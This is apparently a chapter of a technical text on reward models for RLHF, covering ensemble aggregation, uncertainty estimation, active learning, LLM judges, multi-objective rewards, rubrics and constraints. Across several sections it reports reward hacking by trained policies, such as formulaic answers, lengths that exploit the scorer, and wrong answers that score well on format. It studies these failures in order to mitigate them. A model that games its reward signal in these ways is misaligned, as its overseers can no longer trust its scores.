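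For best-of-N, they drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. All three rules (mean, worst-case and variance-penalised) beat the average result from a single reward model, as scored by the large reward model. The improvement was about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. With noisy labels, quality eventually fell when they used the mean, but not with the other two rules.

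Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but did not stop it. With a small penalty of 0.01, they prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which hurt the policy's performance.

The team also tracked how much the ensemble's five members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Training on the mean had evidently moved the policy towards responses on which the members disagreed.

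With a KL penalty of 0.01, the unifying formula gives λ = 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50, which is 500 times the value that worked. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's β and the adversary's β have different roles and need not be equal. They also suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for error bars of the wrong size. So the formula relates the rules to one another, but developers still have to choose λ by experiment.

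The experiment's setup also favoured ensembles because the only label errors were random reversals. The same large reward model labelled the training data and scored the final responses, so a consistent bias in its labels would have counted as quality. Annotators who consistently prefer long answers would teach that preference to all five members of the ensemble.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and reached a less optimistic conclusion. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to three billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to the source.

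The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less, but they behaved very differently under optimisation. In both the Reddit and assistant tasks, two reward models with different pretraining picked different responses from the same 16 more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining shared more of their mistakes, and increasing model size did not reduce this overlap.

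These differences affected how well the ensembles generalised. Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining did better than ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds beat single reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, and found that all three worked better than the worst-case rule. The median is not always cautious, though. In the ten-member example it is 2, and the two dissenting members have no effect on it.

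Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote overly long ones, and the assistant overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, all the members gave a high score to a wordy reply that did not answer the user. The members differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, so they still learned from the same web text and the same human comparisons. These experiments do not show how much more an ensemble would gain from members with different training data.

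### Merging the members into one network

An ensemble of four has to run four networks for every response. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) reports that scoring took 4.04 times as long as with a single reward model. Weight averaging avoids this slowdown. Developers train several reward models from the same starting model, average their parameters, and use only the resulting network, as in WARM (Ramé et al., 2024).

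The merged network gives only one score, so developers can no longer estimate uncertainty from disagreement among ensemble members. They also lose the benefit of varied pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on weight averaging has used only models that differ in fine-tuning.

Fu and Xue merge parts of a network instead of whole reward models. They copy certain layers of a language model into eight versions, called experts. One expert is always active, and each token also activates two, four or six of the other seven. After training the network on human comparisons, they merge the eight experts into one by taking a weighted average, so the final reward model is no slower than an ordinary one. Training takes about two hours, compared with one for a single reward model and four for the ensemble.

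They trained policies against different reward models, all based on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the policies' responses. The table shows how often the policy trained with a merged reward model won and lost. The remaining comparisons were ties:

| Opponent trained on an ensemble of four with | Merged, four experts chosen | Merged, six experts chosen |
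|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.8% won, 17.1% lost | 22.0% won, 17.6% lost |
| Worst case | 27.0% won, 9.6% lost | 28.3% won, 11.5% lost |
| Variance penalty | 16.5% won, 9.6% lost | 23.9% won, 13.7% lost |

Both merged versions also generally did better than WARM according to a larger reward model's scores. But the larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. The quality of policies trained with the merged models still peaked and then fell, although it stayed well above that of policies trained with a single reward model.

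In an indirect comparison of the ensemble rules from the same table, the policy trained on the mean did best against both merged reward models, and the policy trained on the worst case did worst. This disagrees with what Coste and colleagues found with noisy labels. However, reward models of this size were weak. In a separate accuracy test on helpfulness comparisons, an ordinary reward model scored 44.6%, which is worse than guessing, and the ensembles scored about 55%. The ranking of the rules could easily change with better reward models in the ensembles.

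### Giving uncertain responses less influence

A developer can leave a score as it is but reduce its effect on the policy. This matters particularly for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO has the policy write a group of responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each one:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

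*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one wrong score can distort training on a whole group of responses. In its example, four responses answer a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, but a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20, which raises the group's mean to 9. The long answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one gets −0.15, so training discourages the good answer.

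The UARM method starts with a reward model that predicts several quantiles of the score instead of one number. The quantiles divide the range of possible scores into slices of equal probability. The developers then set aside some rated responses. For each one, they start from the narrowest run of neighbouring slices and count how many they need to cover the true rating. They choose the number of slices that covers 90% of these ratings. The error bar for a new response is the width of that many slices. This requires numerical ratings, because a comparison doesn't provide a true score to cover.

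UARM next converts each width into a noise variance $n_i^2$. It estimates how much of the group's spread reflects real differences by subtracting the average noise variance from σ². If $s^2$ is what remains, the new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

The first factor is the same kind of shrinkage that corrects for the winner's curse. It is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very uncertain one. UARM therefore weakens the effect of uncertain low scores as well as uncertain high ones, whereas a pessimistic rule would lower an uncertain low score further.

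In the example, the group's variance is about 44. Suppose the long answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The average noise variance is then 25.75, which leaves $s^2$ = 18.25. The long answer's advantage drops from 1.66 to 0.40, a large improvement. But the good answer's advantage also drops, from −0.15 to −0.22, because UARM still compares it with the ordinary mean of 9. An obvious change to test is calculating the mean with the same reliability weights.

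The conversion from interval width to noise also seems to overestimate the noise. For normal errors, half the width of a 90% interval equals 1.645 standard deviations, but Pan and colleagues divide the full width by 1.645, which makes the noise variance four times too large. If the average noise variance exceeds the group's total variance, every advantage in the group shrinks to almost zero and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt.

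In tests on three sets of rated responses, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the responses with the narrowest error bars and measured how well the predicted scores explained the true ratings. UARM's scores explained 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5% of the variation, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best competing methods. Pan and colleagues also claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they report no experiments that train a policy, and they leave most of that work for the future. The guarantee behind the error bars holds only if new responses resemble the held-out ones, and training will gradually make them differ.

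### How hard it is to beat the plain mean

When Afrin and Shihab tried CARE on maths problems, they compared it with five other combination rules. Their five reward models can form 31 different panels of one to five members, and they gave every panel the same answers. A small language model had written up to 32 answers per problem. With all five members and 32 answers, the rules chose this many correct answers on the 120 test problems:

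| Rule | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE, which models hidden shared factors | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Worst case | 13 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the members' error covariances | 13 |

Choosing at random would have found a correct answer to about four problems, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer available. The pessimistic rules got one more problem right than the mean did, a difference well within the range of chance.

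The full panel of reward models chose the correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single member (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's score by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139). The best single reward model overstated its choices by 0.104 more than the mean did. Every alternative to the mean except the covariance-based weights made the overstatement worse.

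For the three rules that found 13, the data are compatible with anything from two fewer correct answers than the mean to five more. Choosing among 32 answers is also fairly mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 2.5, compared with 8.4 in the largest search by Coste and colleagues. Pessimism could matter more under stronger optimisation. For best-of-N with a few dozen responses, a developer has little reason to prefer a more complicated rule than the mean.

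### What pessimism costs

If the mean score were correct on average for every kind of response, including those that selection favours, choosing the response with the highest mean score would give the best average quality. Penalising uncertainty could then only make the results worse. The penalty helps when uncertain high scores tend to be too high, or when a bad response does more harm than a good one does good.

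Even a small penalty can make a response much less likely, because the policy's probabilities depend on exp(score/β). If β is 0.1 and a response has an error bar of 0.5, the Gaussian form lowers its score by 0.25/0.2 = 1.25 points, which divides its odds under the optimal policy by $e^{12.5}$, about 270,000. The policy will almost never write that response, even if it is excellent.

Pessimism also lowers scores that are probably already too low. In the earlier shrinkage example, quality had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a response scores −3 with a typical error of 2, the best estimate of its quality is −3/(1 + 2²) = −0.6. The Gaussian form at β = 1 instead lowers the score to −5.

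These losses will fall mostly on unusual responses. Suppose a Welsh speaker asks a question, and five reward models score an answer in Welsh −2, 0, 1, 2 and 4. All five give 0 to an answer in English. The Welsh answer has the higher mean but the lower minimum, so the worst-case rule selects the English one. A policy trained on that rule could learn to answer Welsh speakers in English.

Penalising disagreement among people can have a similar drawback. In the invented Pell Grants example, the mean was near 0 and the standard deviation was 3. At β = 1, the Gaussian form subtracts 4.5 points, so the policy would avoid information that low-income applicants need. But when Siththaranjan and colleagues used a very pessimistic score of this kind, their reward model preferred harmful answers about half as often as an ordinary one. Such a penalty therefore seems reasonable for potentially dangerous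 requests but risky for information that only a minority needs.

### Errors that no penalty catches

If all members overrate a response by the same amount $c$, every rule's score rises by $c$:

$$-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-(r+c)/\beta}\big] = c - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The variance does not change, so neither does the penalty, however large λ is.

Pessimism can even make a shared error more harmful. In the ten-member example, suppose the disputed response is truly worth 1.2, and the rival response contains an invented quotation and is worth −1.1, but all ten members overrate the rival by 2. Ranking by the mean selects the better response, while every pessimistic rule in the table selects the one with the invented quotation. Lowering the scores of disputed responses favors any response the members score alike, including one they all score wrongly. A policy that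 learns formulaic answers that every member scores highly, as in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, avoids the penalty.

### Asking people about uncertain cases

People can supply the information that a penalty lacks. When a response's score is uncertain, a person can judge the response to settle that case, or the judgement can be used as training data to improve the reward model's scores for similar responses. Choosing which comparisons people should label by how much the labels are expected to improve the model is called active learning.

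In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied this idea to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They trained an ensemble of reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) report that choosing pairs this way made better use of people's comparisons in about three-quarters of the tasks. They then tested whether it would also work for language.

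One experiment used 92,858 existing human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with the labels hidden at first. Each selection method could reveal 4,096 labels, choosing each pair from 16 random candidates. One method chose the pair whose predicted preference was closest to 50%. Another chose the pair on which the ensemble members' predictions differed most. A third, Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and used its scores to choose the pair. None of them produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing pairs at random.

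A prediction near 50% was probably a poor guide because it often reflected aleatoric uncertainty, which another label does not reduce. Disagreement between an ensemble's members should avoid this problem because it measures epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving therefore tested it separately. To know the correct probability for every pair, they trained one reward model on all the comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's actual error was at most 0.36.

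A correlation of 0.36 between disagreement and error is better than nothing, but it is too weak to reveal most large errors. If the two followed a joint normal distribution, people who checked the 10% of pairs with the most disagreement would find only about 25% of the pairs with the largest errors.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they had all started from one pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found more disagreement between members with different pretraining, which supports this explanation. Gleave and Irving also warned that their test might understate the benefits of active learning, because it could only choose from existing pairs. A system that writes new responses could create more informative comparisons.

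Later results have been more positive. *RewardUQ* reports that Melo, Dwaracherla, Das and their colleagues used uncertainty to get more from each comparison in work from 2024 and 2025. Their methods used small heads or a Bayesian last layer on top of a pretrained language model, so their estimates also depended on one shared model. Similarity between ensemble members therefore cannot fully explain the earlier failure. The amount of aleatoric uncertainty may also matter, since Gleave and Irving found that it varied greatly between their pairs and was often large. A developer can cheaply test whether choosing uncertain pairs helps by spending half of an early labelling budget on them and half on random pairs, then comparing the two resulting reward models on a random test set.

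### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A training run usually produces far more uncertain cases than people can judge. In the earlier example, the policy writes eight responses to each of 512 prompts at every step. Each set of eight responses forms 28 pairs, which makes 14,336 pairs per step. Referring 10% of these pairs to people over 1,000 steps would require about 1.4 million judgements, or about 24,000 hours of work at one minute per judgement.

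Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, estimate advantages from comparisons between pairs of responses, which lets them measure the reward model's uncertainty about each comparison. They use the reward model for pairs where its uncertainty is low and send the rest to a large language model that reasons before it judges. Such a judge handles unfamiliar responses better than an ordinary reward model does, but it takes too much computation to use on every pair.

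This was significantly more accurate on reward model benchmarks than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The team also reports that the approach improved the policies they trained. The judge only has to be right more often than the reward model on the pairs it receives. Its labels do not also have to improve the reward model's predictions on other pairs, as new labels had to in Gleave and Irving's experiment.

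But the reward model's confident mistakes never reach the judge, so a developer could also send a random sample of confident, high-scoring responses to people. If 2% of these responses contain an invented quotation, people who check the quotations in a sample of 200 against their sources have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If they checked 200 uncertain responses instead, they might never find the problem.

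## Splitting the judgement into several objectives

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to remove limescale from a kettle. The chatbot tells them to boil equal parts of vinegar and water in it, wait half an hour and rinse, then add a splash of bleach to the vinegar if any scale remains. Mixing bleach with vinegar releases poisonous chlorine gas. Raters who don't know this may prefer the answer for its clear instructions, and every member of an ensemble trained on their choices may score it highly. A rater who has to answer a separate question about harm at least has a reason to check whether adding bleach is safe.

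Here are invented scores from 0 to 4 for this answer and for a rambling one that forgets the rinsing:

| | Correctness | Harmlessness | Completeness | Brevity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar, then bleach | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Vinegar only, rambling | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

A developer who saw only the averages could not tell the dangerous answer from the dull one. The separate scores show the conflict, and the developer can check each one by asking a chemist about harmlessness, using a list of steps to check completeness, and counting words for brevity. The developer can also change the weights without collecting new labels. Dropping brevity and counting harmlessness twice gives the first answer a score of 1.75 and the second 3.25. With a single reward model, the raters have already weighed these qualities against each other in their comparisons, so changing the weights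 would take new comparisons.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a training run whose failure showed in the separate rewards but not in their total. They trained a policy on maths problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had started to write short, well-formatted but wrong answers, which raised the combined format and length rewards from about 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2.

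### Whether one number is enough

Researchers have also argued about whether a single reward could be enough in principle. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried, and some social skill to keep others from stealing them. The reward is a single number at each time step, which they argue can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

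Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted sums rule out some compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for helpfulness and harmlessness. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness $1-w$, the first two policies get $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, at least one of which is always 5 or more. The third always gets 4, so no weighting selects it, even if the developer considers it the only acceptable policy. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) similarly objects that a weighted sum assumes any value can compensate for any other, as completeness and brevity compensated for poison gas in the kettle example.

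Defenders of a single reward have a good answer in Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, who prove that a single reward can represent a goal exactly when the preferences behind it satisfy five axioms. One of them, independence, requires that someone who prefers A to B still does so after mixing both equally with the same third option. Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can break this axiom. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average harmlessness is at least 0:

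| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 3 | −1 | No |
| C | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |

The developer prefers A to B, but prefers the mixture containing B to the one containing A. So a defender of using a single reward can argue that goals a single reward cannot express are inconsistent in a precise sense.

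Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward can rank all policies the same way as a rule for combining objectives only if a weighted sum of the objectives also ranks them that way. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward therefore can't reproduce the rankings given by maximising the worst-scoring objective, meeting a threshold on one objective before improving another, or putting objectives in strict order of priority. They require the reward to rank every policy correctly because training rarely finds the best one. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, finding it would be trivial for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

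Bowling's and Skalse's results are compatible. They leave open whether to keep the axioms or the rules that break them, which is not a mathematical question. The choice also matters less for language models than it might seem, because a reward model scores finished responses. A developer can take the lowest of a response's four scores and use it as an ordinary single reward. A single reward cannot express the lowest of the policy's *average* scores. For example, with two objectives, a policy that alternates between answers scoring (4, 0) and (0, 4) averages 2 on both, so the lowest average ranks it above a policy that always scores (1, 1). Taking the lowest score of each response reverses the ranking, giving 0 for the first policy and 1 for the second. For safety, most people would want the response-by-response rule, since a harmless answer to one user does not undo the harm to another.

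To explain where abilities come from, Silver and colleagues suggest that many different rewards might produce similar abilities. Their hypothesis could therefore be true of rewards that nobody can check. Vamplew and colleagues do address oversight, arguing that an agent with separate rewards can adapt quickly when people's priorities change and can explain a decision by naming the trade-off behind it. They also propose that overseers repeatedly choose among policies with different trade-offs, review the results and adjust the choice, though they concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers. They offer no experiments on whether overseers do better this way, but these practical arguments are a stronger reason to split a reward model than the limits of weighted sums.

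### Separate scores from human raters

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is an early large example of a split by objective. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose the better of two responses, following one set of guidelines for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta trained a separate reward model for each, reasoning that one model would struggle to do well on both. The models' accuracy on held-out comparisons was:

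| | Helpfulness comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% |

The helpfulness model judged safety almost as well as the safety model did. The difference was clearer on safety pairs where annotators had called one response "significantly better". The helpfulness model was wrong on 10.1% of these pairs and the safety model on 5.7%. This is weak evidence that splitting improved accuracy, because each model had also learned from some data of the other kind, and the comparison includes no single model trained equally on both kinds.

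Meta's safety score also only ranks responses. In 35% of the safety comparisons both responses were unsafe, so a response could win while still being dangerous. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, dealt with this by asking for more. Their crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the same pair twice, for helpfulness and for harmlessness. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings. A second network, the cost model, learned harmfulness by minimising

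$$-\log\sigma(C_w - C_l) - \log\sigma(s_w C_w) - \log\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

where $C_w$ and $C_l$ are the costs of the more and less harmful response, and $s$ is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The left-hand term is the usual loss for comparisons. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. If the crowdworkers mark the bleach answer unsafe, a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss and a cost of −1 adds 1.31.

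Scores from comparisons alone have an arbitrary zero, but this cost has a meaningful one, so an overseer can test it by looking for dangerous responses among those with negative costs. Some dangerous responses will be among them. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all their rounds gave 14% of test responses a cost with the wrong sign.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. When they instead collected one overall preference for the first round's responses and trained on that, helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with the split. The split version also used safety labels and a different training method, so asking separate questions may explain only part of the difference.

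Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, split the response as well as the judgement. Their annotators marked the exact words that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked incorrect or unverifiable facts, and noted missing information. The researchers used these marks to train three reward models, one for the relevance of each part of a sentence, one for the factual accuracy of each sentence, and one for the completeness of the whole response. If an annotator knew that bleach does not dissolve limescale, the kettle answer would get a good factual score for the vinegar and a bad one for the bleach, but none of the three categories covers danger.

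On questions with long answers, this training did better than training on overall preferences in all three error categories. But the feedback took longer per answer. In about six minutes per question, annotators could either mark up one answer or compare four, which gives six pairs.

Later datasets replaced comparisons with ratings. In HelpSteer2, which Nvidia released in 2024, people rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM, a reward model from the same year, predicts many such ratings and uses a second, small network to set their weights according to the prompt. For example, correctness could get more weight for a factual question than for a request for a poem. An overseer can read each predicted rating, but also has to check the network that sets the weights.

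### Rules and rubrics

People can answer an even narrower question if developers write down a rule and ask whether a response breaks it. DeepMind did this for its 2022 chatbot Sparrow, and trained a model on people's judgements to predict whether a response broke a rule. For its rule-based rewards of 2024, OpenAI used a language model to check whether short statements about a response were true, such as that it contains an apology or sounds judgemental. A formula with fitted weights turned the answers into a reward, which OpenAI added to the score of an ordinary reward model. OpenAI could then change its policy on refusals by editing the statements rather than collecting thousands of comparisons.

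The same rules applied to every prompt of a given kind. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instead uses a separate list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and a language model grades the response against them. A rubric for the kettle question could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Bleach answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names an acid that dissolves limescale | 3 | Met |
| Says to rinse the kettle | 2 | Met |
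| Uses fewer than 80 words | 1 | Met |
| Does not suggest mixing dangerous chemicals | 5 | Not met |

The bleach answer earns 6 of 11 points, or 0.55. If whoever wrote the rubric had not thought of dangerous mixtures, the answer would have earned 6 of 6. An overseer can read a rubric to see exactly what the reward contains, but the reward does not penalize a fault that no criterion mentions, so training does not teach the policy to avoid it.

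*Rubrics as Rewards* also points out that checking a maths answer against the known solution is a rubric with one criterion, so developers can use checkable rewards and longer rubrics in the same run. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in maths even when the final answer is right.

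Current systems tend to combine fixed rules, task-specific evaluators and learned reward models, a practice that Yuan and colleagues describe as growing. In the experiments in *STAGE* (2026), a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters can grade a response on 15 criteria separately or give one overall score that takes all 15 into account. Separate scores are worth reading before they are averaged, because an average can hide a failure on one criterion. If each score ran from 1 to 5, a drop from 5 to 1 on harmlessness would lower the average by only 0.27.

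### Keeping groups of people apart

Splitting the judgement by attribute does not help when people disagree about which response is better for them. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a two-line answer about the kettle and 40% always prefer numbered steps. The optimal policy for a single reward model with β = 0.1 gives the two-line answer 98% of the time, as in the earlier example of type A and type B responses.

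A policy that reproduced the split, writing the short answer 60% of the time, would give people the answer they prefer only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, compared with 60% for a policy that always writes the short answer. A policy can give everyone the answer they prefer only if it has information about who is asking.

The two groups might agree that the short answer scores 4 for brevity and 2 for completeness, and differ only in which they care about more. Developers can then use one set of attribute scores for both groups and weight them differently for each user. If the groups disagree about the scores themselves, for example about whether a joke is offensive, developers need a separate reward model for each group, or one model that takes the group as an input. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) recommends keeping rewards separate wherever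 values or stakeholders conflict.

Developers often don't know which group a rater belongs to. Suppose each rater picks their group's preferred answer 90% of the time, so that 58% of all choices favour the short answer. If the dataset has one anonymous choice per person, it looks the same as if every rater favoured the short answer 58% of the time. Recording which choices came from the same rater removes the ambiguity. After five such comparisons, the majority of a rater's choices identifies their group 99% of the time. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, estimates the groups together with a reward model for each, then trains the policy to maximise the reward of the worst-served group.

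Separate models also divide the data. With 10,000 comparisons, a group that makes up 10% of raters supplies 1,000, which was too few for a useful reward model in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Small groups may therefore need a mostly shared model with a small part specific to each group, which brings back some of the majority's influence.

### Whether narrower questions are easier to judge

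Dai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed more often when judging helpfulness (69.00%) and safety (66.53%) separately than when giving a single overall preference (61.65%). If all pairs were equally hard, these rates would mean that a rater sides with the majority 81% of the time on helpfulness, 79% on safety and 74% on overall preference. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the labels also approved at least 90% of the helpfulness and safety labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

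This is good evidence that each question is easier to answer, but not that the combined judgement is more reliable. If disagreements about helpfulness and safety are unrelated, two crowdworkers would agree on both only 46% of the time. Someone still has to decide whether helpfulness or safety matters more when they conflict, and that decision may have caused the disagreement in the overall preferences.

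Wu and colleagues report higher agreement on each kind of error than on overall comparisons, and attribute it to more concrete definitions. Annotators mostly agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error, though seldom on where exactly the error began and ended. Raw agreement can make narrow questions look easier than they are. If only 10% of sentences contain an error, two people who mark 10% of them at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

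$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

*BLUEX v2* (2026) measures agreement on 200 judgements of whether answers to Brazilian university entrance questions met a criterion. Two people agreed on 94.5% of them (kappa 0.82). A language model grader agreed with one person on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64). Its most common error was to accept a criterion that people rejected. *BLUEX v2* describes leniency as preferable to strictness in a benchmark that ranks models, but leniency is the more harmful error in training, because a policy is rewarded for every criterion it can appear to meet.

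Graders agree with people most when the criterion refers to something checkable. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five language models and three people judged the same answers. On a rubric with a verifiable standard, the models agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another. On two subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%. *BenGER* (2026) found a similar pattern in German legal reasoning, where agreement was highest on structured criteria and lowest on presentation and form. In the same study, the correlation between the grader's and people's marks for a correct result was 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on solutions written by language models. This drop matters for training because a policy produces only model-written solutions.

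A rubric may work largely because it contains the official answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small, cheap models graded exam answers much as expensive ones did, with no bias towards long answers. Without the rubric, the graders gave higher scores and agreed less with one another. Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer. These results may not carry over to the tasks for which developers most need a reward model, such as writing a condolence letter, because those tasks have no official answer.

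Rewording the criteria until graders agree does not reliably bring their grades closer to people's. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made language models agree more with one another but not with people. It also cites work in which examples, added context and a separate request for each criterion tended to help, while more complex rubrics hurt. But grading the 4.1 million responses of the earlier training run on 15 criteria would take about 61 million separate requests.

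Several scores are also less informative if they all rise together. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) describes helpfulness and harmlessness as often negatively correlated, and an overseer wants to see that conflict. Scores can also be correlated because they share a bias. Most of ArmoRM's attribute scores rose with verbosity, so it subtracts a correction for it.

A developer can test for this leak by adding two accurate but irrelevant sentences about the history of kettles to the bleach answer. The brevity score should fall, and the correctness and harmlessness scores should not change. If those two scores rise across a few hundred such edits, they are partly measuring length.

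These studies measured how well people or graders agree on narrow questions. They did not test whether splitting a reward model helps overseers find more of its faults. The closest evidence, from *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, is discouraging, because a breakdown of an agent's expected rewards did not by itself significantly improve people's understanding. A direct test for language models would be easy to run. Researchers could plant a known fault in a reward model, such as an extra point for goblins, and show half of the reviewers its total scores and the other half its scores for each attribute. They could then count how many reviewers in each half find the fault.

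## Combining the objectives into a training signal

A policy update needs one number per response, so a developer with separate scores for correctness, harmlessness and brevity has to choose an aggregation rule, the formula that combines them. The wrong rule can ruin a training run even when every score is accurate.

### Weighted sums and minimums

Suppose three responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) for helpfulness and harmlessness. As in the example from Vamplew and colleagues, no weighted average of the two scores ranks the third response first, because it always gets 0.45 and one of the other two always gets at least 0.5. If each response is instead scored by the lower of its two scores, the third ranks first with 0.45, and the other two get 0.

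With a KL penalty, the rule for combining the objectives changes how often the policy produces each response. If the starting model produces all three responses equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces the compromise 23% of the time with equal weights and 98% of the time with the minimum.

As before, the conclusion changes if developers judge the policy by its average scores. A policy that tosses a coin between the first two responses averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise on both objectives. Mixing the two responses can produce any pair of averages on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the compromise lies below that line. If it had scored (0.55, 0.55), equal weights would have selected it. Maximizing a weighted sum therefore misses only compromises that some mixture would match or beat on average. Missing them matters for safety but hardly for brevity.

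Using the minimum score also has problems. It depends on the arbitrary zero of each reward model's scores, so developers first have to put the scores on a common scale. Also, improving a response on any objective except its worst doesn't raise the reward, which can slow learning.

### Constraints

Developers may find it easier to say how much harm they will tolerate than how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues maximised the helpfulness reward $r$ while limiting the average cost $c$, their measure of harm:

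$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d$$

A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit $d$ into a penalty on harm, and the training reward becomes $r - \lambda(c-d)$. The algorithm alternates between training the policy on the current reward and updating λ. It raises λ when a moving average of the cost is above the limit and lowers λ when the average is below it, though never below zero. Dai and colleagues also divide the training loss by $1+\lambda$. At λ = 1 the two objectives have equal weight, and at λ = 9 harm has 90% of the weight. The policy is therefore always training on a weighted sum of the two objectives, and the constraint only sets the weights.

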